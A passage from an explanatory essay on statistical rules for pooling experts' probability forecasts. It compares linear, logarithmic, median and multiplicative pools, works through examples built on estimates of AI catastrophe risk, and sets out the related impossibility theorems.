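For these reasons, Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. Eventwise independence suits a group that wants its collective opinion to represent its members issue by issue, but it doesn't ensure that the opinion reflects the information they hold. Linear pools with fixed weights also generally give different results depending on whether the group pools before or after learning something new.

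This verdict is compatible with the model of one reliable expert, in which the reader should believe exactly the linear pool. Dietrich and List were assessing fixed rules for groups in general, whereas the model's justification for pooling depends on what the reader thinks of these particular experts, and the weights have to change as evidence about their reliability comes in. Arguments from accuracy aside, someone who wants to adopt a survey's mean as their own credence needs reasons to think their situation resembles the model.

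The procedural defence requires readers to accept less, but for a single question about AI catastrophe it gives no reason to prefer the mean to the median or the equally weighted logarithmic pool. Those methods also treat all respondents alike and use only their answers to that question.

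## When is it right to average the log odds?

A group that averages probabilities with fixed weights can get different answers depending on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. Both then learn of a finding that they agree is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first forecaster's odds rise from 1/99 to 4/99, a probability of 3.9%, and the second's rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 80%. The average of their new probabilities is 41.9%. If they had averaged before learning of the finding, the group would have started at 25.5% and updated to 57.8%.

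Averaging the log odds gives 28.7% whether we pool the probabilities before or after updating on the news. Before the news, the geometric mean of the odds is √(1/99 × 1) = 0.1005, a probability of 9.1%, and multiplying these odds by 4 gives 0.402. After the news, the geometric mean is √(4/99 × 4), which is also 0.402.

### Why the order makes no difference

The proof uses the logarithmic pool in its general form. For each outcome ω in a partition,

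pooled probability of ω = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

Here Pᵢ(ω) is member i's probability for outcome ω, and c is the rescaling constant. Dividing one pooled probability by another cancels c, so with only two outcomes the rule reduces to the geometric mean of the odds.

Madansky's requirement of external Bayesianity is that pooling and then updating on shared evidence give the same result as updating and then pooling. Dietrich and List give a short proof that logarithmic pools meet it. Let L(ω) be the probability of the evidence if ω is the true outcome. By Bayes' rule, each member's new probability for ω is Pᵢ(ω) × L(ω), divided by a number that is the same for every outcome. Pooling these new probabilities gives something proportional to

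P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ × L(ω)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

Because the weights add up to 1, the last factor equals L(ω). Pooling first and then updating also multiplies the old pool by L(ω), so the two results are identical after rescaling. For a yes/no question, the shared evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, and therefore to their average.

Anyone who controls when information comes out can manipulate a group without this property. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) cites Raiffa's observation that members may try to gain influence by insisting that the group count their opinions before an experiment's result is known. In the example, the forecaster at 50% would want to pool before the news. An externally Bayesian group also doesn't need to meet again when new data arrive, because it can update its old pooled opinion.

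The proof assumes that all members agree on L, so it doesn't apply to forecasters who disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. But the evidence doesn't have to be certain. Jeffrey conditioning is a version of Bayes' rule for experiences that make a claim more likely without settling it. Wagner (2010) shows that a pooling method is externally Bayesian exactly when it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning, provided the experience is described by how much it multiplies the odds rather than by the resulting probabilities.

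The linear pool's dependence on order has a reasonable explanation in the model of one reliable expert. In that model, a reader who starts with equal weights should also treat the finding as evidence about which forecaster is reliable. The forecaster at 50% had given the finding a probability about 2.4 times as high as the forecaster at 1% had, so the reader should now give them weights of 71% and 29%. With these weights, the average of their updated estimates, 80% and 3.9%, is 57.8%, the same figure the group gets by pooling first. The inconsistent figure of 41.9% comes from keeping the weights equal after the finding.

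A logarithmic pool with fixed weights avoids the inconsistency because its weights do not change as evidence accumulates about which members forecast better. Faria and Smith report Lindley's complaint that fixing the weights in advance is perverse, since a group should come to favour its better forecasters. External Bayesianity is therefore most attractive when the members have the same information, or when they have agreed to count each other equally whatever happens.

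### Other rules with the same property

Logarithmic pools are not the only externally Bayesian rules. Dietrich and List point out that the weights may depend on the members' opinions, as long as shared evidence never changes the weights. On a yes/no question, shared evidence doesn't change the gaps between people's log odds. A rule could therefore give less weight to forecasters far from the rest, or all the weight to whoever is in the middle. With an odd number of forecasters, the second rule is the median. The median of the invented panel of five is 5%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 17.4%, whether the forecasters update before or after the median is taken.

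Theorists have had to add further conditions to single out the logarithmic pool. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that it is the only externally Bayesian formula under "certain regularity conditions". Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described the externally Bayesian rules more generally. Faria and Smith spell out the main extra condition, which they call a likelihood principle. It requires that, apart from rescaling, the group's probability for an outcome depend only on the outcome itself and the members' probabilities for it. Another condition is that the outcomes can be divided into at least four sets of non-negligible size.

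These conditions still allow some odd rules. The general formula is a logarithmic pool multiplied by an arbitrary function of the outcome, and some of its weights may be negative. For example, a function that doubled the odds of catastrophe would turn 10% into 18% even if every expert said 10%. Genest's theorem, which concerns continuous quantities, excludes these odd rules by requiring the same formula for every outcome.

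Faria and Smith call the likelihood principle "strong and rather arbitrary", and Dietrich and List find the extra axioms "technical and arguably not independently compelling". How someone divides their probability among the other outcomes can show how much they know about the subject, but under the likelihood principle, the group can't use this to set that person's weight.

A newer theorem by Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, uses conditions that are easier to accept. The classic theory considers only evidence that leaves every outcome possible. Dietrich also requires pooling and updating to give the same result in either order when shared evidence rules some outcomes out. In addition, small changes in the members' opinions must not make the group's opinion jump, and the group must consider all outcomes equally likely if every member does. Only logarithmic pools whose weights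 add up to 1 meet all these conditions.

But Dietrich's theorem applies only when there are at least three outcomes, and the older results only when there are at least four. On a yes/no question with an odd number of respondents, the median satisfies all the conditions of both. For a single p(doom), external Bayesianity therefore counts against the mean but gives no basis for choosing between the logarithmic pool and the median.

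### What an extreme answer tells us

In 2021, Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts, partly because of external Bayesianity and partly because it had done well on questions with known answers. Alex Mennen argues the opposite in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. They disagree, among other things, about how much weight to give an extreme forecast.

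The case for Sevilla's side is easiest to see when an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%. The mean is 5.05% and the logarithmic pool is 1.04%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the mean hardly changes, at 5.005%, while the logarithmic pool falls to 0.33%. The mean almost ignores a tenfold difference in the opinion of the person who knows most, which seems wasteful. However, the example assumes that the extreme forecaster is better informed, and someone who knew that should give the insider more weight under any rule.

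Mennen argues that extreme probabilities don't always rest on stronger evidence. For example, two experts might predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin, although 10% is much the less extreme number. The mean of their probabilities for that sequence is 5%, but averaging their log odds gives about one in 3,000. The distance between a forecast and the forecaster's starting point, which need not be 50%, is what indicates evidence.

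If everyone starts from 50%, averaging log odds can work well. A commenter on Mennen's essay simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different, unknown times. The probability starts at 50% and drifts as evidence comes in, so more extreme forecasts tend to come from experts who watched longer. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings.

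For AI catastrophe, people disagree about the starting point. If they start near 50%, the forecaster at 0.1% has probably moved furthest. But if they start from humanity's record of surviving every previous technology, the forecaster at 90% has probably moved furthest, and the logarithmic pool largely discounts the opinion that took the most evidence to reach.

Another commenter offered a different justification, which assumes that each forecaster would give the right answer if not for a random error in their log odds. Suppose the right answer is 1%. Half of a large group overstate the odds tenfold, giving 9.2%, and the other half understate them tenfold, giving 0.1%. The mean probability is 4.6%, but averaging the log odds recovers 1%. Mennen objected that with few forecasters the average of log odds is not the best estimate, because an upward error changes the probability more than an equal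 downward error. The commenter agreed, but noted that with many forecasters the average log odds approach the right answer, while the average probability does not. The median would also do well if the errors were spread evenly around the right answer.

### The list of outcomes matters

Mennen's best-known objection uses the earlier example of three experts who each favour a different one of three events, A, B and C. Averaging the log odds separately gives each event 32.5%, so the three figures add up to less than 100%, although one of the events must happen. A commenter replied that we should rescale the figures so that they add up to 100%. Rescaling gives each event one third, as does the full logarithmic pool.

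Mennen replies that the pooled probability of A now depends on which other questions were asked. It is 32.5% if the experts are asked only about A, and 33.3% if they are also asked about B and C. The change is also predictable, because splitting "not A" into parts can raise the pooled probability of A but never lower it. Someone who knows that their probability will rise should raise it now.

The effect can be much larger. Splitting "catastrophe" into extinction and disempowerment reduced the two earlier forecasters' pooled probability from 10% to 6.25%. Splitting "no catastrophe" has the opposite effect, as in this invented example:

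| | Catastrophe | AI progress stalls | AI advances safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Logarithmic pool | 15.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Both forecasters give a catastrophe a 10% chance, so pooling their answers to a yes/no question would give 10%. Pooling over the longer list gives 15%, because they disagree about the other outcomes, and that disagreement lowers the pooled probability of those outcomes.

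In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (2021), Sevilla blames the merging of B and C into "not A", not the logarithmic pool. Merging outcomes causes trouble for Bayesian updating too. A commenter on the piece describes a high-school student who hopes to go to Harvard. One observer thinks it unlikely because Harvard rejects most applicants. Another thinks it equally unlikely because the student loves science and will probably choose a more technical university. When the student does very well in a mathematics contest, the first observer raises the probability of Harvard and the second lowers it. Whether the contest result supports "not Harvard", and how strongly, depends on what each observer thinks "not Harvard" would involve.

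Mennen answered that the discrepancy in the A, B and C example comes entirely from the experts' different beliefs about what happens if A is false. The full pool uses these beliefs and the yes/no pool does not. Both diagnoses fit the mathematics. If all the experts divided "not A" between B and C in the same proportions, splitting it would not change the pooled probability of A. Sevilla's defence therefore works only if we know which list of outcomes to use, and he admits that he doesn't know how to choose the right level of detail.

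Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, note that the only way to guarantee consistent results is to have everyone report probabilities for the finest partition. That is feasible for three events but not for the future of AI, and a survey that asks only for a p(doom) uses the coarsest possible partition. This also limits the value of external Bayesianity. The two observers might agree about how likely a strong result is for students whom Harvard rejects, those who choose to go elsewhere and those who attend. The order of pooling and updating would then not matter on the full list. But the observers would still disagree about the likelihood ratio for "Harvard" against "not Harvard", so the guarantee would not apply to the yes/no question.

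### Careless answers and exact zeros

Mennen points out that because log odds have no limits, one careless answer can have an arbitrarily large effect on their average, even in a large group. Suppose 99 people say 10% and one says one in a billion. The mean probability is 9.9% and the logarithmic pool is 8.5%. If the last person instead says 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the mean is still 9.9%, but the logarithmic pool drops to 1.1%.

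The same thing can happen when experts give a whole distribution for an uncertain quantity. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, warn that a single expert can rule out large parts of the range for the whole pool, and that a very narrow distribution has a similar effect. An analyst can exclude such an expert or, as they propose, put a probability distribution on the weights and learn them from data. Learning the weights is not much use for an event like human extinction, because no one could observe it and then score the experts.

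If one expert gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool does too. Theorists have usually considered this a serious defect, but Baccelli and Stewart defend it for people who start from the same prior, rule nothing out at first, and learn only true facts. In that case, a zero means that someone has learned a fact that rules the outcome out.

Suppose, for example, that four outcomes, A, B, C and D, are equally likely at first. One person learns that D is false, and so gives A, B and C one third each. Another learns that A is false, and gives B, C and D one third each. Together they know that the answer is B or C. The logarithmic pool gives B and C 50% each, as someone with both pieces of information should. The linear pool still gives A and D one sixth each, although between them the two people have ruled out both.

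This defence doesn't cover the seven people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who gave AI-caused extinction a probability of zero. None of them could have learned a fact that rules it out for the rest of the century. Their zeros more likely reflect rounding of small numbers or overconfidence. Such answers violate a principle that Lindley called "Cromwell's rule", as Baccelli and Stewart mention, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

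Dietrich proves that if a group's members may hold any opinions at all, including ones that leave no outcome everybody considers possible, only dictatorships meet his conditions for shared evidence. Extending the rule to such groups would therefore break those conditions unless one member's opinion always prevailed.

### Probabilities for decisions

Mennen's last argument is that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a possible catastrophe that would cause a loss of 50 units. Two equally trusted experts put the risk at 10% and 0.01%. The precaution is worth buying at the mean of 5.0%, where its expected benefit is 2.5 units, but not at the logarithmic pool of 0.33%, where its expected benefit is less than 0.2 units.

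Under logarithmic pooling, one very confident optimist could lead the group to reject almost any precaution. If the optimist now says one in a billion, for example, the pool falls to about 0.001%, and the group would refuse to pay 1 unit to prevent a loss of 50,000. That is reckless if there is an even chance that the expert at 10% is right, because if that expert is right, the precaution is worth 5,000 units.

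A commenter suggested choosing the scale to suit the purpose, averaging probabilities for bets and log odds for forecasts that will be scored. Mennen replied that under a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting what they believe, the best number to report is the same one they should use for a bet. The reply is sound, but it also weakens the argument from decisions. Both pools produce a probability that can be used to calculate expected value. Expected value is an average over the probabilities that might be correct, and an expert's answer need not be one of them.

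In the group whose members misjudge the odds tenfold in either direction, nobody's answer is correct. The true risk is 1%, so the precaution has an expected benefit of only half a unit and is not worth its price. Someone who used the mean probability of 4.6% would expect a benefit of 2.3 units and buy the precaution. Averaging probabilities is right for a reader who thinks one of the experts has the correct figure. If the experts are making noisy estimates of the same figure, with errors symmetrical in log odds, averaging the log odds comes closer to the truth.

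## Can any pooling rule have all the properties we want?

The linear pool gives an event the same probability however finely a survey splits the outcomes, and the logarithmic pool gives the same result whether a group pools before or after learning something new. With more than two outcomes, the only rules that have both properties and always preserve unanimity are those that copy one member. Preserving the members' shared judgements about which events are unrelated is harder still. Doing so matters most for estimates that break AI risk into a series of steps.

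### Updating and splitting

Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem that Madansky proved in 1964 about linear pools with fixed weights. Suppose two people have the weights w and 1 − w. They give some piece of evidence the probabilities e₁ and e₂, both above zero, and after learning it they would give a catastrophe the probabilities c₁ and c₂. Pooling before the update and pooling after it then give results that differ by

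w(1 − w)(e₁ − e₂)(c₁ − c₂) / (we₁ + (1 − w)e₂)

The difference disappears only if a factor in the numerator is zero, which happens if one person has all the weight, if the two agree on how likely the evidence was, or if they agree on how likely a catastrophe is given the evidence. The earlier forecasters who started at 1% and 50% disagreed on both probabilities, so their group could end up at either 57.8% or 41.9%.

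If there are at least three possible worlds, no pooling rule can satisfy eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity without making one member a dictator. Only linear pools satisfy the first two properties, and by Madansky's theorem, the only externally Bayesian linear pools are dictatorships.

A single yes/no question is again an exception. If nobody answers 0% or 100%, the equally weighted logarithmic pool meets all four conditions, and so does the median of an odd number of answers. The conditions conflict when a survey distinguishes between outcomes such as extinction and permanent disempowerment.

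Changing the weights doesn't solve this problem. In the model of one reliable expert, the reader keeps the two orders consistent by giving more weight to experts who had thought the evidence more likely. But each expert's influence on the pooled probability of a catastrophe then depends on how likely they thought a different event was, which violates eventwise independence.

Requiring whole-number answers creates another conflict. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner 2014) describes a theorem for cases with at least three outcomes in which the members and the group must choose probabilities from a finite list, such as whole percentages. If the group's probability for each outcome depends only on the members' probabilities for that outcome, the group's probabilities must either always match one particular member's or be fixed regardless of what the members think. Averaging fails because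 the average of 10% and 11% is not a whole percentage, and rounding each average separately can make the total 101%. Allowing the group more decimal places than its members used solves the problem.

### A catastrophe in two steps

Suppose that AI causes a catastrophe only if developers build a system able to overpower humanity and the system then tries to do so. Two invented forecasters, a pessimist and an optimist, both treat these steps as independent, meaning that learning whether one step happens would not change their probability for the other. Each of them can therefore multiply the two probabilities:

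| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Optimist | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Mean of the column | 60% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Logarithmic pool of the column | 66.3% | 40% | 22.0% |

Averaging the final answers gives 37.5%, but multiplying the mean step probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.45, or 27%. For two people who both consider the steps independent, the gap is

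w(1 − w) × (difference on the first step) × (difference on the second step)

Here the gap is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. The formula shows that a linear pool of two people preserves their shared judgement of independence only if one of them has all the weight or they agree on the probability of at least one step. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this theorem to Laddaga (1977) and to Lehrer and Wagner (1983). In a larger group, the gap is the covariance between the members' answers on the two steps. It is positive if people who worry more about one step tend to worry more about the other.

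The linear pool gives the second step a probability of 45% overall but 62.5% if the first step happens. In the pooled probabilities, one step is evidence for the other, although neither member treats it that way.

The logarithmic pool avoids this if we apply it to the four joint outcomes:

| | Both steps | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
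| Optimist | 3% | 27% | 7% | 63% |
| Logarithmic pool | 26.5% | 39.8% | 13.5% | 20.2% |

The pooled steps have probabilities of 66.3% and 40%, whose product is 26.5%, so they are still independent. The reason is that each forecaster's probability for a joint outcome is a product, and a geometric mean of products is the product of the geometric means. If the forecasters' probabilities are a₁ and a₂ for the first step and b₁ and b₂ for the second, then

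(a₁b₁)^w₁ × (a₂b₂)^w₂ = (a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂) × (b₁^w₁ × b₂^w₂)

The other three outcomes split in the same way, and so do the outcomes of a longer list of steps if everyone considers the steps independent of one another. The lower figure of 22% comes from asking only whether both steps happen, which merges the other three outcomes into one.

### Where the logarithmic pool fails

The logarithmic pool doesn't preserve every shared judgement of independence. Suppose two other forecasters agree that each step has a 50% chance and that the steps are independent, so both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. They disagree only about whether an AI company will issue a public warning. If both steps happen, one thinks a warning is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely. If either step doesn't happen, both think a warning is 50% likely.

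There are now eight joint outcomes. The logarithmic pool over all eight gives each step 44.4%. If the steps were independent, a catastrophe would be 19.8% likely, but the pool gives it 16.7%. The forecasters' disagreement about the warning reduces the pooled probability of the outcomes in which both steps happen, so the pool preserves neither the independence nor the 25% on which they agreed.

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show that this can happen whenever a third event depends on two independent ones. They also prove that the logarithmic pool preserves the independence of two events if everyone would still consider them independent after learning about any of the other events. The example doesn't meet this condition, because someone who expects a warning mainly when both steps happen will, after hearing one, think the second step more likely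 if the first has happened.

Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that if there are at least five possible worlds, only a dictatorship, which always adopts one expert's probabilities, can both preserve every shared judgement of independence and satisfy the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the pooled relative probability of two worlds can't depend on opinions about any others. The linear and logarithmic pools both satisfy this principle, so the theorem applies to them. The logarithmic pool can still preserve independence between two yes/no steps, because two such steps make only four worlds.

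Pennock and Wellman prove that a rule must still be a dictatorship even if it has to preserve independence only between the basic events in a model, and not between elaborate combinations of them. This holds when there are three or more basic events and the rule must also preserve unanimity and satisfy the likelihood principle. Without the unanimity requirement, another rule qualifies, but it gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the experts believe.

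The table below compares four rules when at least two members have some influence. The multiplicative pool multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool | Median for each event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent with three or more outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps the members' opinions if they agree on everything | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
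| Keeps their probability for an event if they agree on that event | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Only for evidence that just rules outcomes out | Only for yes/no questions with an odd number of answers |
| Keeps steps independent if everyone considers all the events independent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps every shared judgement of independence | No | No | No | No |

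Elkin and Pettigrew call the multiplicative pool externally Bayesian without the qualification, because they consider only evidence that eliminates some outcomes and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. When shared evidence shifts the odds without eliminating any outcome, the rule counts it once for each forecaster. If five forecasters all learn of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 and then multiply their probabilities, the finding raises the group's odds by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, instead of 4.

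A rule that returns the set of all the members' opinions has every property in the table, as Elkin and Pettigrew point out, but it doesn't produce a single number.

### Multi-step estimates of AI risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) gives the best-known multi-step estimate. Its argument has six premises: (1) powerful AI systems with certain properties become feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that behave as intended are much harder to build than ones that don't; (4) some of the misaligned systems seek power; (5) this disempowers all of humanity; and (6) the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Each premise has a probability conditional on the earlier ones, so a single person can multiply the probabilities without assuming that the premises are independent. Carlsmith put the overall probability of such a catastrophe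 by 2070 above 10%.

Carlsmith mentions two ways the product can be too low. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises pushes the answer down. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. A catastrophe could also happen if some premises are false, so the product is a lower bound.

Pooling several people's answers adds another difficulty, which grows with the number of steps: averaging their final answers gives a different result from averaging their probabilities for each step and then multiplying. If one forecaster gives each of the six steps 90% and another gives each 50%, their final answers are 53% and 1.6%, with a mean of 27%. Multiplying the mean step probabilities gives 0.7⁶, or 12%.

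The order of the steps can matter too. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one person gives a first event a 20% chance, and a second event a 40% chance if the first happens and 60% if it doesn't. Another person's figures are 80%, 80% and 30%. Averaging at each step puts the chance that both events happen at 50% × 60% = 30%. But if we ask the same people about the second event first, and then about the first event given the second, their averages are 63% and 52.9%, which multiply to 33.3%. Averaging each person's own probability that both happen, 8% and 64%, gives 36%.

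Pennock and Wellman prove that only a dictatorship can pool each conditional probability separately, give the same result in every order and preserve unanimity. Someone who pools answers to a multi-step argument step by step therefore has to choose an order in advance. One natural choice is the order in which the events would happen.

*Dissolving AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) surveyed 42 people about the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's. It used their answers to generate many "synthetic" forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds, which put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at 1.6%. A commenter pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.65%.

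Generating synthetic forecasts also affects the result, because it can combine one person's answer on one step with someone else's on another. Doing this with the pessimist and the optimist adds two forecasts, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% and 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. The mean of all four forecasts is 27%, the same as multiplying the mean step probabilities, and their logarithmic pool is about 18%. For the two real forecasts alone, the mean was 37.5% and the logarithmic pool was 22%. If the draws for different steps are independent, the synthetic forecasts don't preserve any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic about every step.

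The commenter also noted that the gap between the two kinds of average compounds when we multiply the probabilities of uncertain steps. Suppose the estimates for a step are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their mean is 3.6 times their logarithmic pool. If we pool the estimates for two such steps separately and multiply the results, the product of the means is about 13 times the product of the logarithmic pools.

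The commenter preferred the arithmetic mean when deciding what to do, for much the same reasons as Mennen. Froolow doubted there was a principled reason to prefer either average here, and thought the distribution of the synthetic forecasts was more important. The risk was below 1% in 33.2% of those forecasts and above 35% in 7.6%.

The commenter observed that someone with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns could describe it as an even chance of facing a 19% risk or a 1% risk, or as a 10% chance of facing a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of facing a 0.1% risk. Both descriptions are correct, because the spread depends on which draw we treat as already settled. Froolow's spread comes from disagreement among respondents. It doesn't show how likely our world is to be low-risk unless one of the synthetic forecasts is right about it.

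### Which requirement to give up

Eventwise independence is the easiest of these requirements to do without. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who consults two professors. He suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he also asks them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and plans to disregard anyone who gives a positive probability. If one professor does, all the weight should go to the other. Under eventwise independence, the answer to the test question can't affect the pooled probability of anything else, so he can't use it to set the weights.

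Elkin and Pettigrew cite a practical argument for independence preservation from Kyburg and Pittarelli, who showed that a group whose rule violates it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the example of the pessimist and the optimist, a ticket that pays $100 if both steps happen is worth $37.50 according to the linear pool. If the group also still treats the steps as independent, it values the same ticket at 0.6 × 0.45 × $100 = $27. Someone could sell the group the ticket for $37.50, buy it back for $27 and make a certain profit of $10.50.

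But the linear pool's probabilities are coherent, so betting on them alone can't guarantee a loss. The group faces a certain loss only if it bases some bets on the pool and others on its members' belief that the events are independent. It can avoid the loss by giving up that belief.

There may be good reason not to require that a pooling rule preserve independence. Suppose a reader thinks that either the pessimist or the optimist is right about both steps, with equal probability. If the first step happens, the probability that the pessimist is right rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and the second step's probability becomes 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%, as in the linear pool. Each forecaster considers the steps independent, but they aren't independent for a reader who doesn't know which forecaster to believe. Multiplying the averages, which gives 27%, suits a reader who thinks that being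 right about one step is unrelated to being right about the other.

Dietrich and List also question whether a group should preserve accidental independence. On a fair die, for example, "an even number" and "a one or a two" are independent because their probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, multiply to the 1/6 chance of rolling a two. Slightly loading the die would usually destroy this independence, so a group has little reason to protect it. Dietrich and List find it more plausible to preserve independence that has a causal basis, as when two separate dice are rolled and neither affects the other.

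*Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner, 2011) shows that pooling that gives peers equal weight can almost never preserve every case of independence, but a natural method can preserve independence for any finite list of questions fixed in advance.

Premise-based pooling offers a similar way out. The group pools its members' probabilities for the basic events, called premises, and then derives the rest using an estimate of how the premises are correlated. If the two steps are the premises and the group treats them as independent, it can average its members' probabilities for each step to get 27%. If unanimity matters only for the premises, it can instead average the log odds for each step, which gives 26.5%. Dietrich and List compare the procedure to how a rational agent reasons from premises to a conclusion, and suggest that people's probabilities for compound events are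 often by-products of their views on the basic ones.

They admit that no purely formal test identifies the basic events. Under one test they consider, an event is basic if we can express it in a simple sentence, without connectives such as "and" or "or". "AI causes a catastrophe" passes that test as easily as either step does, and if we treat it as the premise, linear pooling gives 37.5%.

The choice of premises can also override a unanimous conclusion. Suppose one forecaster gives the two steps 90% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 90%. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 18%. Averaging the step probabilities and multiplying gives 30%, and the logarithmic pool over the four joint outcomes gives 36%. If each forecaster is an expert on the step they consider unlikely, the risk is only 4%, and if each is an expert on the step they consider likely, it is 81%. A group whose members know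 about different steps therefore has reason not to adopt the shared 18%. If the members instead judged the overall risk first and chose step probabilities to match, the 18% better reflects what they believe.

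## What if the forecasters hold different evidence?

Even on a single question, a group can have good reason to reject an answer that all its members give. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. They started from the same prior, and each has since studied something the other knows nothing about. Every average of their answers is 25%, but the figure that takes account of everything they know depends on where they started:

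| Shared prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio of each forecaster's evidence | Odds given all the evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1/3 | 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 10% |
| 25% | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3 | 25% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 3 | 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1 | 50% |

Suppose two forecasters start from the same probability of a catastrophe, see different evidence, and both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence against a catastrophe, and the two findings together are stronger than either alone, so the combined estimate should be below 25%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence for a catastrophe, and the combined estimate should be above 25%. The average is right only if they started at 25%, in which case neither has learned anything that changes the odds.

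Log odds show what the average leaves out. Let ℓ₀ be the log odds of the shared prior, and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the log odds of the forecasters' answers. Forecaster i's evidence has added ℓᵢ − ℓ₀. The equally weighted logarithmic pool is

ℓ₀ + [(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + … + (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)]/n

but all the separate evidence together supports

ℓ₀ + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + … + (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

The average reflects how much evidence a typical forecaster has, not how much the group has in total. If a hundred more people each found new evidence of the same strength and also arrived at 25%, the average would still be 25%.

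### Multiplying instead of averaging

The same reasoning works for any list of outcomes. Let p(ω) be the shared prior for outcome ω, and Lᵢ(ω) the probability of member i's evidence if ω is the true outcome. By Bayes' rule, Pᵢ(ω) is proportional to p(ω) × Lᵢ(ω), so Lᵢ(ω) is proportional to Pᵢ(ω)/p(ω). If the members' findings are independent of one another once we know the true outcome, we can multiply their likelihoods. Someone who had seen everything would then give ω a probability proportional to

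p(ω) × P₁(ω)/p(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω)/p(ω) = P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω) / p(ω)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the multiplicative pool with a correction for the prior, which would otherwise count n times. If the prior makes all outcomes equally likely, the correction has no effect after rescaling.

Dietrich and List derive this family of rules from one requirement, which they call individualwise Bayesianity. The group should reach the same probability whether one member learns something before the group pools its opinions or the whole group learns it afterwards. Take the two forecasters with a prior of 10%, and suppose one of them has not yet seen their own evidence. The group pools 10% and 25% to get 25%. If the group then learns the missing evidence, which triples the odds, it arrives at 50%, as before.

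They prove that if nobody gives any outcome a probability of zero, only multiplicative pools meet this requirement. The proof begins with members who all consider every outcome equally likely, and P₀ is the group's opinion in that case. The first member could have reached any opinion P₁ from equal probabilities by learning evidence with likelihoods proportional to P₁. The requirement implies that this evidence multiplies the group's opinion by P₁. Repeating the step for every member gives P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₙ, before rescaling. The only remaining choice is P₀, and making it proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹ gives the formula above.

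This theorem also holds for a single yes/no question, unlike the theorems that single out the linear and logarithmic pools. If forecasters have separate evidence about p(doom), it rules out the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool.

It also conflicts with unanimity preservation, as the example of the two forecasters at 25% shows. Dietrich and List find that condition compelling only when the group members have the same information.

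If members also have different priors, Dietrich and List divide each member's probabilities by that member's own prior and apply the combined evidence to a group prior, such as the logarithmic pool of the individual priors. Suppose one of the forecasters at 25% started at 50% and the other at 10%. Their likelihood ratios of 1/3 and 3 cancel out, and the logarithmic pool of their priors is 25%. The group's probability should therefore stay at 25%, even though the two forecasters' evidence points in opposite directions.

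### Learning from someone else's number

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, reach the multiplicative rule by asking how one person should respond to another's credence. Strictly, Bayes' rule requires the listener to know how likely the other person was to give that answer if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. Few people could say this about a colleague, let alone a stranger. The paper's shortcut is to assume that the chance of hearing the answer q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then q/(1 − q), which is the other person's odds:

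new odds = own odds × other person's odds

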